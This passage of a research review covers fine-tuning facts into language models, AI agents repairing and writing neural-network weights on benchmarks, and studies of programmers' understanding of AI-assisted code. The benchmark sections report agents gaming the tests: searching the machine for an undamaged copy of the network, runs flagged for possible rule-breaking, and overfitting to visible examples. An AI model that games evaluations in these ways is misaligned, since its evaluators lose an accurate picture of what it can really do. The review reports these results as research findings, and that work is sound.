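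*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of people stepping in to correct AI agents to find the computations behind the agents' mistakes. Before each run, the researchers wrote down whether they expected a localized edit to beat training the model to imitate the corrections. The results refuted two of their prediction rules, and none of the low-compute measurements they tried could reliably predict which method would do better.

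Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on new facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the facts 97% to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of two-step questions based on them, such as who is head of state of the country she is a citizen of. The unedited models correctly answered just over half of the equivalent questions about facts they already knew, so the general difficulty of two-step questions doesn't fully explain the lower score.

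Shi proposes that the second step begins to read the country from the hidden states in the middle layers, and that fine-tuning leaves the old country there. To test this, Shi replaced the hidden state at that point in Qwen2.5 with the one the model produces for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Swapping in the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

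The explanation also suggests a better way to edit. Shi added a term to the fine-tuning that pulls the hidden state towards the model's own reading of "Japan", and accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, depending on the model. This method also relied on strong optimization, but versions that pulled hidden states towards other targets, such as the word the model should output, did no better than plain fine-tuning. The edits still damaged other facts, though. After an edit meant to change only one person's country, Qwen2.5 got right only 66% of the facts it had previously known about other people, such as their citizenship, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

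## AI agents that repair and extend networks by editing weights

Researchers have also tested their understanding of a network by writing part of it themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They worked out from the weights how earlier layers build up to these neurons, then wrote the weights of a new network by hand, without training it, to do the same job. Its neurons responded to curves of various sizes and orientations much as the original neurons do.

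The team wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides about the same project, Olah offers this exercise as one answer to the question "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" No optimizer adjusted these weights, so the objection to the optimized edits in Alpaca doesn't apply. InceptionV1 might still detect curves differently from these neurons while giving similar responses, just as Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks gave the same answers. But the researchers based their design on InceptionV1's own weights, which makes this less likely.

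Language models can now do some of this work. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, posted on 2 November, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what a small network does from its weights, repair faulty networks and write new ones. They call this weight-space programming. It excludes the use of gradients, which are calculations used in training to determine how to adjust each weight.

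### Writing a network from the rules of a game

In one experiment, Astra received the rules and source code of Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. In a single reply and without tools, it wrote the 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game. This network scored 517 on average, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) think the trained network was a weak baseline, since other researchers have trained networks that score far higher on a similar version of the game.

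Goworek and colleagues got scores of 514, 550 and 307 when they repeated the experiment. To check whether Astra was remembering a network, they invented two versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. Wertheimer altered his parallelograms for the same purpose. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on the new versions, but Astra passed the test by writing new networks that averaged 515 on both.

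The researchers then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the Breakout network into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks. Astra had apparently designed a simple program and translated it into weights.

It did much worse on tasks that no simple program can solve. It wrote networks for recognizing handwritten digits without access to any images, and they were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and a trained network of the same design reaches 97%.

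A model can also understand a game and still fail to write a network that plays it. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program in Python that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found a similar gap on 20 families of unpublished games. The best model's networks won 56% of episodes on new levels, while the four strongest models' Python programs won 97% to 100%. A tester who saw only the networks would underestimate how well the models understood the games.

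Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that writing a network from scratch isn't evidence that a model understands weights produced by training. Similarly, the programmers in Naur's story could presumably have written their own compiler, but they had trouble extending someone else's. Asking a model to repair a trained network is a more direct test of whether it understands trained weights.

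### Planting bugs that require a diagnosis

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can debug trained networks. It used 42 public networks with between 1 million and 230 million weights, built for tasks such as classifying images, processing text and recognizing speech. An AI agent planted two or three bugs in each network, changing at most 3% of the weights. The bugs move weights, reorder them or reverse their signs. This destroys no information, so an exact repair is always possible.

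Faro and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each of its 16 first-layer units responds to a pattern of strokes, and the second layer combines the units' outputs into a vote for one of the ten digits. One bug mirrors the patterns of six units, and another mixes up the order in which the second layer reads those six. Correcting only the order sends the responses to the right places, but the six units still respond to mirrored patterns.

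Each problem had to pass three tests before it could enter the benchmark:

1. The bugs are hard to spot. The changed weights look like normal trained weights, and the damage shows only when the network runs.
2. There are no shortcuts. A fix that raises the score without addressing the bugs must recover less than 50% of the lost performance, and undoing any one bug alone must recover less than 20%.
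3. An exact repair exists. The agent that planted the bugs has to restore about 100% of the original performance, using only the tools and budget that the solver will have.

The second test matters most for interpreting a pass. A solver that doesn't understand the damage could delete the damaged part, replace it with an average of similar parts, or refit a layer to the available examples. In the digit network, refitting the second layer to 50 labelled digits recovers roughly a third of the lost accuracy. The bug-planting agent therefore had to try such workarounds, alone and in combination, and redesign any problem where one reached 50%. It also had to put the bugs in essential parts of the network.

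Of the 50 problems that passed these checks, Faro and colleagues later dropped 8 because simple tricks could solve them. The agent had missed a workaround in about one problem in six, so a few of the remaining 42 may still have one. The third test shows that a repair fits within the budget, but the agent that wrote the repair already knew what the bugs were. The test doesn't show that a solver without that knowledge has enough time to find the repair.

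### What the solver gets, and how it scores

The solver, another AI agent, receives the damaged network and some labelled examples. It has 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, each of which runs the network on up to 1,024 inputs and can record its internal activations. The solver can analyse the weights in Python and change up to 3% of them, but it can't use gradients or any other form of training.

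The solver is not told that the network has bugs. It learns only the network's score and the score of "another network with the same architecture", which is the undamaged original. It therefore has to discover what is wrong as well as how to fix it. By contrast, someone who edits a fact with ROME knows what the model should say afterwards, and a model working on SWE-bench has a bug report.

When time runs out, the testers run the edited network on examples the solver has not seen. They then calculate recovery:

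Recovery = (repaired score − damaged score) / (original score − damaged score)

For example, suppose a classifier was right 71% of the time, the bugs reduced this to 12%, and the solver raised it to 49%. The recovery is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12), or 63%. Faro and colleagues count a problem as solved at 75% recovery, or about 56% accuracy here. A workaround that satisfied the second admission test would leave accuracy below 41.5%. The classifier has therefore improved more than the known workarounds allow, but not enough for the problem to count as solved.

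The formula compares what the networks do, not their weights. This is sensible because reordering a network's units doesn't change what it computes, as long as the next layer reads them in the new order. Many of the bugs involve reordering, so a solver can fully repair the function without putting every weight back.

### How much the agents recovered

Nineteen models each tried all 42 problems twice. The table shows the averages for eight of them.

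| Model | Recovery | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4% | 0% |

Twelve of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%, and five recovered less than 10%. Of the 42 problems, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 13 that no other model did, and 11 were not solved by any model. Models have improved quickly, as none released before September 2026 solved more than one problem.

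Most repairs either worked almost completely or didn't work. Faro and colleagues averaged each model's two attempts at each problem, which gives 798 results. Recovery was at least 95% in 78 of them and between 60% and 95% in only 34. This pattern is expected if the admission tests worked, since workarounds and single fixes recover little, while undoing all the bugs recovers nearly everything. Recovery of at least 95% is therefore quite good evidence that the agent found what was wrong with that network.

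Six models tried a different shortcut, searching the computer for an undamaged copy of the network. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 46% of its trials and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34%. They couldn't have found one, because the testers kept the original weights elsewhere. Each of the models that Faro and colleagues compared did worse in the trials where it searched, perhaps because it searched when it had nothing else to try.

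### Edits that agents made and then undid

Faro and colleagues knew where the bugs were, so they could check how far each failed attempt got. They say finding the bugs was the easy part, and 13 of the 19 models did so in at least two-thirds of their trials. The most common failure was to edit a damaged weight and then undo the edit. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not improved the score.

The benchmark makes this likely, because fixing one bug alone hardly helps. Similarly, someone repairing a lamp with a dead bulb and a blown fuse may replace the bulb, see that the lamp still doesn't work, conclude that the old bulb was fine, and put it back.

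One of the problems was a text classifier with two bugs, where fixing only one didn't change the score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found and fixed the first bug. Fable undid its fix because the score hadn't moved. Astra kept its fix because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and then found the second bug. Astra's reason for trusting the edit didn't depend on the score, which seems closer to what we mean by understanding a fault.

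But Fable's decision doesn't show that it misunderstood the first bug. The instructions told every solver to keep an edit "only if its gain is clearly larger than its standard error", and an agent that followed this would discard most correct first steps. When an edit to damaged weights brought no gain, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept it about half the time, while most other models kept it between a quarter and a third of the time. Some of that difference may come from how strictly the models followed the instructions.

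The agents may also have diagnosed the bugs less often than the figures suggest. A trial counted as having found the bugs if the agent edited any damaged part or named a damaged layer in a hypothesis. Because the bugs often affected many layers, an agent that tried edits in several places would often touch a damaged part by luck. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a specific layer, it picked a damaged one 84% of the time, but a random choice among layers of the same kind would have been right 63% of the time. Across the models, the advantage over chance ranged from 4 to 26 percentage points. An edit in the right place could also be wrong, in which case the agent was right to undo it.

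Better testing might have helped some agents. The GPT models more often proposed running the network on the same examples before and after an edit, which makes small gains easier to see. Yet GPT-6 Luna proposed this most often and recovered only 10%. The agents also mistook a symptom for the cause. In 6% to 26% of their hypotheses, depending on the model, they blamed poor calibration of the network's output, and at most 11% of those hypotheses were right. The output was usually wrong because of damage earlier in the network.

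### Two hours instead of 25 minutes

Faro and colleagues gave three models different amounts of time on nine of the problems, chosen to include easy, medium and hard ones. The table shows average recovery, and how many forward passes the median trial used when the agent had two hours.

| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | Two hours | Forward passes in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% | 93 |
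| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% | 303 |

Gemini 4 Neon solved only 2 of 18 trials in 25 minutes, mostly because it ran out of time. With two hours, it solved 12 and overtook GPT-6.2 Sol. The 25-minute results therefore understate how well it understood these networks, and the order of the models in the main results depends partly on speed. The Claude models also tended to stop early, although they were told to keep working until time ran out. Claude Opus 5.5 typically stopped after about 18 of its 25 minutes.

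More time also allows more trial and error, and the two-hour runs had a limit of 1,000 forward passes instead of 50. Faro and colleagues argue that the limit wasn't a constraint, because the agents used so few of the 1,000. Neon's median 25-minute trial used only 14 of its 50 passes, which supports their argument. But the median two-hour trial used more than 50 passes for all three models, so these results don't show how well the agents would have done with two hours and the old limit.

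Blind guessing is unlikely to explain the improvement. The instructions for planting bugs call for problems that can be solved "by reasoning, not by search", and they rule out problems that require trying many values. They recommend unknowns with many possible values, such as the order of 12 attention heads, which has 479,001,600 possibilities. Even 1,000 attempts would cover hardly any of them, so the solver has to compute the order from evidence, for example by matching each head's activations to the input the next layer requires.

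Trial and error can involve understanding when the agent learns about the fault from each test. An agent might suspect a layer, test it, and use the result to decide where to look next. In one trial, GPT-6.2 Astra spent 19 of its 25 minutes on a layer that only looked broken before it followed new evidence to the real fault. People debug programs the same way, and a wrong first guess seems a poor reason to say they don't understand the fault. Trial and error is a shortcut when the agent learns only that a change raises the score. Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models showed signs of this, often reaching 75% recovery on the visible examples but almost never keeping it on the hidden ones, like the programming agents that overfitted to visible tests.

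### Several ways to stop a loop

The best-known result in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* shows how hard it can be to tell diagnosis from search. Astra had to improve the mathematical performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Qwen kept getting stuck in loops, repeating the same few lines until it reached the length limit for its answer. Astra traced the loops to a direction in the model's activations and edited two layers to counteract it. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33%. The edit let the model finish more of its answers but didn't teach it any mathematics. Astra couldn't make a similar improvement to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

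This looks like a correct diagnosis followed by a repair. But Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that Astra needed roughly 8 hours and 28 forward passes to choose which weights to change and by how much. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under constraints, did the same job in a couple of runs of about a minute each and changed only an eighth as many weights. Barry worked this out after studying Astra's edit. The comparison suggests that Astra found the numbers by trial and error, but it leaves open how Astra arrived at the diagnosis.

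In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude edited the last stage of the model instead of the direction Astra had found. It made the choice of words more random and adjusted how readily the model wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. Randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. Two different edits therefore passed the same test, and neither result shows that the loops came from the part the agent edited. The edits to random attention heads in Alpaca raised the same problem.

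Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that computes edits from the network's activations. On one benchmark's tasks about reasoning loops, this procedure scored 0.373, compared with 0.284 for Claude Opus 5.5. The procedure's designer may understand a great deal about networks, but the procedure does not need a diagnosis of the particular model.

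### Reading, fixing and writing compared

Those tasks come from *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark that tries to prevent trial and error by restricting how often an agent can run the network. It has 42 tasks of five kinds. In the reading tasks, the agent must work out what a network does from its weights alone, with no forward passes. In the fixing tasks, it repairs a fault, sometimes with a few measurements. In the writing tasks, it starts from weights that are all zero. In the fourth kind, it must recognize that a requested edit is impossible, and in the fifth, it must compress a network.

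The score for a repair starts with the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, which is much like recovery. Penalties then reduce it:

Score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computing)

Damage is the loss of performance on other tasks, and the last two terms measure how much of each budget the agent used. Suppose an agent achieves 60% of the possible improvement, reduces performance elsewhere by 10 percentage points and uses half of each budget. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.43. Damage lowers the score much more than a large edit does, so the formula fits the idea of a modification test fairly well.

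| Model | Reading | Fixing | Writing | Recognizing impossible edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's score for fixing covers only 9 of the 13 tasks, because the researchers didn't run it on the four about reasoning loops. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic audit flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until a person reviews them. These include 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 77 runs.

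The two strongest models did much better at writing networks than at fixing them. That fits Maier's distinction, since a model that writes a network can choose a design it understands. But the fixing tasks may also be harder for other reasons. Only half of all 42 tasks had a reference solution that used nothing beyond what the agent had. The other solutions needed access the agent lacked, such as gradients for fitting the weights. Those solutions show that a repair exists, but not that anyone could find it by analysing the weights.

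The last column is more worrying because it shows how well the models could tell difficult but possible edits from those that would need knowledge the network never learned. The Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give. They could sometimes repair a network but couldn't tell whether a repair was possible, which an engineer who understood the network would often know.

High scores for reading networks should also be interpreted with care, because a model can often guess what a network does from a few clues. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra could name the game a network had learned to play. Goedecke (2026) showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of Python turn the first layer of such a network into a picture of the board. In the picture for Breakout, the player's possible positions form a line along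 the bottom. The prompt also labelled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects".

Goworek and colleagues tested this with three games they invented. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, including what each action did. Both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 fell to chance on the familiar games when the researchers shuffled the weights, so Astra wasn't merely guessing from the size of the network. Kundu found a clearer case of guessing, in which Claude examined the middle layers of networks trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English, and answered "English" in all 15 runs.

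In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 examine an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of vehicles and animals. Claude correctly saw that the ten outputs fell into two groups. Ahmed then reordered the outputs without changing how the network worked. Claude still found the two groups from the weights, but it named the outputs from memory, in the standard order, so it called the airplane output "bird". Ahmed didn't test editing, but warns that an edit that improves a score may likewise come from search instead of understanding.

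### Adding an ability

Repairing a network restores something it could once do, but Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to add abilities the network had never had. Claude wrote a program that examines a network, runs it on examples and computes the edit, rather than writing the new weights directly.

One network translated simple commands into actions, such as turning "walk twice" into two steps. Its training data included "jump" only by itself, and it mistranslated every combination, such as "jump twice". Claude received the grammar of the commands, the entry for "jump" and 64 commands the network could already translate. Claude's program changed 257 weights, and accuracy on the new combinations rose from 0% to 99.8%. Performance on the old commands didn't change.

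The edit was small because the network could already combine "walk", "look" and "run" with other words. The program gave "jump" the average of the numbers that represent those three words, then connected it to the jumping action. Training the network on examples generated from the grammar worked about as well, at 99.6%, but changed 152,718 weights. Both edits pass the same test, but the smaller one uses facilities already in the network, which the second group of programmers in Naur's story failed to do with the compiler.

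Another network controlled a figure in a simple grid world. The figure could walk to a named object but had never picked one up. From eight demonstrations, Claude wrote a program that raised the network's success rate at picking up objects from 0% to 98.4%. Li and colleagues then described the edit as an explicit rule, with one part for each addition the program made. The rule correctly predicted whether the edited network would succeed in all 2,000 episodes they examined. This test adds a lot to a successful edit because it checks the explanation of how the edit works as well as the result.

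These edits also relied partly on trial and error. Claude could test up to eight versions of each program on examples it couldn't see, and the researchers kept the best version that left the old abilities almost intact. To find out how much studying the network helped, they repeated two image-recognition tasks without showing Claude any weights or outputs. It still had the network's code, the examples and the eight checks. The gain fell from 31.8 percentage points to 10.8 on noisy images, and from 18.0 points to 11.2 on low-contrast images. General knowledge and feedback therefore explain some of the gain, but Claude did considerably better when it could study the network. The researchers ran only one session of each kind without the weights, so the exact figures are uncertain.

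### Rerunning a program and copying an edit

Because Claude's work took the form of a program, Li and colleagues could test it on networks Claude had never seen. They used ten programs that made small image classifiers better at handling noise or low contrast. They ran each program on five other classifiers with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. They gave the program labelled examples for each network but didn't call Claude again. Each program's average gain on these networks was between 83% and 110% of its gain on the original network.

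They also tried copying the edits themselves, adding the same numbers to the same weights in the other networks. This barely helped, and some copied edits did slight harm. Separately trained networks can do the same computation with different units, so weights in the same position may not do the same job. Similarly, a programmer told to "change line 40" might change the wrong line in a colleague's version of a program, but "change the line that sets the starting value" would still work.

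This is a transfer test for the edit, and the programs passed it because they measured each network before changing it. One program put its noise correction in the second, fourth and sixth blocks of the original network, but in the second, third and sixth blocks of another. The transfer was fairly near, since the networks had the same design and task, but it shows that the programs didn't depend on numbers that happened to work on one network.

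The noise correction detects the shift that noise causes in the activations and subtracts it. Removing the main part of the correction lowered the gain from 31.8 points to 10.1, so the edit clearly worked through that mechanism. But when the researchers built the main part in two randomly chosen units of the same block, the gain was 31.9 points, so the helpful computation Claude found could have gone in other units.

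A program written for one version of a network can also fail on a later version. Li and colleagues ran a low-contrast program that Claude had written for the original network on a version that already had the noise correction. The program looked for units that did little on clear images and reused them, including the two that held the noise correction. Of 4,000 noisy images, the network then got 1,224 wrong that it had previously got right. Claude later wrote six new contrast programs for the corrected network, with the earlier program's code and a check that reported any loss on noisy images. None of the six overwrote those two units. They improved performance on low-contrast images by 5 to 15 points and left the noise correction working.

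## Programmers who change code with an AI assistant

A programmer who makes a correct change without help has usually worked out where to make it and what else it affects. An AI assistant can do that work instead, so a correct change may show only that the programmer described the task and accepted the answer. Several research groups have tested how well people understand code they changed or wrote with an assistant. People often got more done with the assistant, but they understood the code no better, and in some experiments they understood it less.

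### Whose understanding?

In their article on machine understanding, Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system alone, the same system with tools, and a combination of systems working as a unit. They focus on AI models but draw parallels with people. We can ask whether a school's graduates understand English, whether they understand formal logic when they have pencil and paper, and whether the scientific community understands consciousness. The community might understand something that no single scientist does.

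Suppose a teacher asks a student to change a program so that it finds the smallest number instead of the largest, and the student has an assistant do it. The student and the assistant have passed as a pair, but the student may not know why the starting value had to change, or may not have noticed that it did.

When a programmer passes a modification test with an AI assistant, how much a tester can learn about the programmer's understanding depends on what the assistant could have done alone. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave developers an assistant that could write correct code for both tasks on request, so developers could finish the tasks without knowing the subject. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) included a task that their model failed on all ten first attempts when it had only the task description,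 so people who solved it with the model had to contribute something. A tester can find out which situation applies by having the assistant try the task without a programmer.

### What people know after an assisted change

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar sports application with 3,818 lines of code. The students added one feature without AI and the other with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. They had 30 minutes for each, and 13 automated tests checked the result. After each feature, they took a 15-point quiz. On some questions, they had to predict behavior, such as what the application would do without a certain block of code.

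| Average result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the first part of the feature | 21.4 | 10.5 |
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Quiz score, out of 15 | 7.86 | 7.27 |

The students passed far more tests with Copilot, but their quiz scores fell slightly. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up 59% of the time if Copilot made no difference). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. With so few students, the study could have missed a real difference of a point or two in either direction.

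The students all worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. This familiarity probably explains some of the improvement in the tests. It should also have helped them on the second quiz, so the lack of improvement there is more striking, though they may have been getting tired.

The number of tests that students passed with Copilot was not significantly correlated with their quiz scores (−0.29, p = 0.29). A rough 95% interval calculated from these figures runs from −0.7 to 0.3, so a strong positive link is unlikely in this group but a weak one is possible. Qiao and colleagues call this a "decoupling" of performance and comprehension, but they compare it with earlier research in which the two were linked, not with the same students' results without Copilot, so the study doesn't show that Copilot removed the link. In one clear case, a student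 passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the quiz. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) cites another experiment in which AI enabled people with only medium comprehension to complete a task that comparable people without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin found that developers with an AI assistant did worse on a later quiz, whereas Qiao and colleagues found no gain. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference (p = 0.01). The developers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, but all of them finished both tasks. Four of the 26 without it did not. The gap in quiz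 scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The quiz tested general knowledge of Trio, not whether the developers understood the programs they had just written, and it didn't ask them to write code. It is closer to the transfer tests used in education research than to a modification test.

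### How they used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to the assistant | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
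| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the better developers may simply have asked better questions. Still, letting the assistant write the code doesn't seem to prevent learning by itself, since the two highest scorers did that and then asked about the code.

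Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split their students by quiz score. With Copilot, students in the upper half went back to look at the code after writing or inserting code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower half. The same caution applies, because people who understand a program may be more inclined to check it. But the lower half spent more of their time reading Copilot's responses, 24% compared with 8% for the upper half. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), some developers read an AI's explanation and almost none of the code, and one of them reported missing vital information that was in the code.

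Assistants can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the later, unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, later unaided scores fell overall by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. How people use an assistant may therefore matter more than whether they have one, but few of these studies assigned people to use it in a particular way.

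### Changing the program again without the assistant

A quiz can't show whether a programmer can make the next change to their code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this ability with 54 computer science students. The students built a browser game in which players place two symbols per turn on a 5 by 5 board and win by filling a row or column. Half the students had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

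The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add another way to win (occupying all four corners), colour the symbols and add a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this extension, so nobody could hand the work to the agent.

The agent users had built better games, but they did much worse on the questions and only about as well on the extension. Using a statistical model, Balepur and colleagues estimated that starting from better code raised the agent users' extension scores by about 18 percentage points, while understanding the code less well lowered them by about 20. The total effect of having used the agent was 4 points, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers didn't control how well each student understood the code, so some other trait, such as patience, could explain part of the link between comprehension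 and extension scores.

If the model is right, the two groups got similar scores because the agent users had a better program to extend and the chatbot users knew their program better. A tester who saw only the extension scores would miss this. Giving everyone the same program would remove the agent users' advantage, but participants would no longer be extending their own code.

The questions about the code also produced uneven results.

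| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap came from the question that requires the least understanding. The two pieces of code do the same thing, so knowing how the game works doesn't help in choosing between them. The gap on the question about purpose is more worrying, but some of it would probably exist without AI, since about a third of the students Lehtinen and colleagues studied had trouble explaining programs they had written unaided.

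The groups scored almost the same on the prediction question, which is closest to Woodward's "what if things had been different?" One version concerned the line of text that shows whose turn it is. The game's code finds this text by its label, "status", and the question asked what would happen if the label changed but the code that looks for it didn't. The correct answer is that the text would never update. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that students who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The students could also see the relevant code, so anyone who knew basic web programming could have worked out the answer without remembering their own game.

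Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a larger program and a stricter second test. They asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and the other ten could only search the web. Everyone then had to add a login function, a similar task, without ChatGPT or the web.

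Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished the first task, as did four of the 10 without it. Of those who finished, only one of the six with ChatGPT also finished the second task, compared with two of the four without it. Comprehension scores were nearly the same in both groups, at 0.59 and 0.62 out of 1.

Alakmeh and colleagues also sorted the students by how much they relied on AI. "AI-steered" students let it plan and write the change, or didn't know how to proceed without it. "Understanding-gated" students worked out the system and the plan themselves but needed help carrying it out. "Self-sufficient" students could do everything alone. The next table shows how many finished each task. The numbers with and without ChatGPT in the last two rows are calculated from the study's totals.

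| Students | Comprehension | First task, with ChatGPT | First task, without | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-steered | 0.36 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Understanding-gated | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-sufficient | 0.73 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Among the students with ChatGPT, the AI-steered ones, who understood the system poorly, finished more often than the understanding-gated ones, who understood it well but needed help. The AI-steered students pasted in what ChatGPT gave them, while the understanding-gated students lost time checking and debugging it. For these few people, finishing the task was a slight sign of poor understanding. The categories are partly circular because the researchers looked at task results and comprehension scores when they created them, so it is unsurprising that self-sufficient students did well at everything.

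The understanding-gated students also show how a failed modification test can mislead. Most drew accurate diagrams of the system but got stuck on details such as how to use its database. One had a working login but ran out of time while setting up access tokens. Programmers can usually look up such details, so the second task was harder than normal work in this respect.

### Looking for faults in generated code

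Technical debt is a shortcut in code that saves time now but makes later changes harder. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) extends the metaphor to cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Other researchers call much the same thing comprehension debt. Oertel and colleagues apply the idea of cognitive debt to individuals, who have it when they don't understand a system well enough for a particular task.

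The researchers measured understanding with planted faults. Each of 35 participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professional developers, wrote one short Java program without AI and another with a chatbot. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests. For a third program, participants read only a description of what it should do. A researcher then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and the participant had to find them without AI or other tools.

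| | Self-written code | Generated with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time taken | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found mutations that participants said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants were 20% faster and found 11% more mutations (8.5 percentage points) with their own code than with generated code. Writing the code took almost 25 minutes without the chatbot and 14 and a half minutes with it, so participants saved ten minutes and later lost only half a minute. They also knew the generated code much better than code they had never seen. But these were single functions, and several participants expected the gap between their own and generated code to grow with the size of the program. The gap was larger for people who had copied the task description into the chatbot and used its code mostly unchanged.

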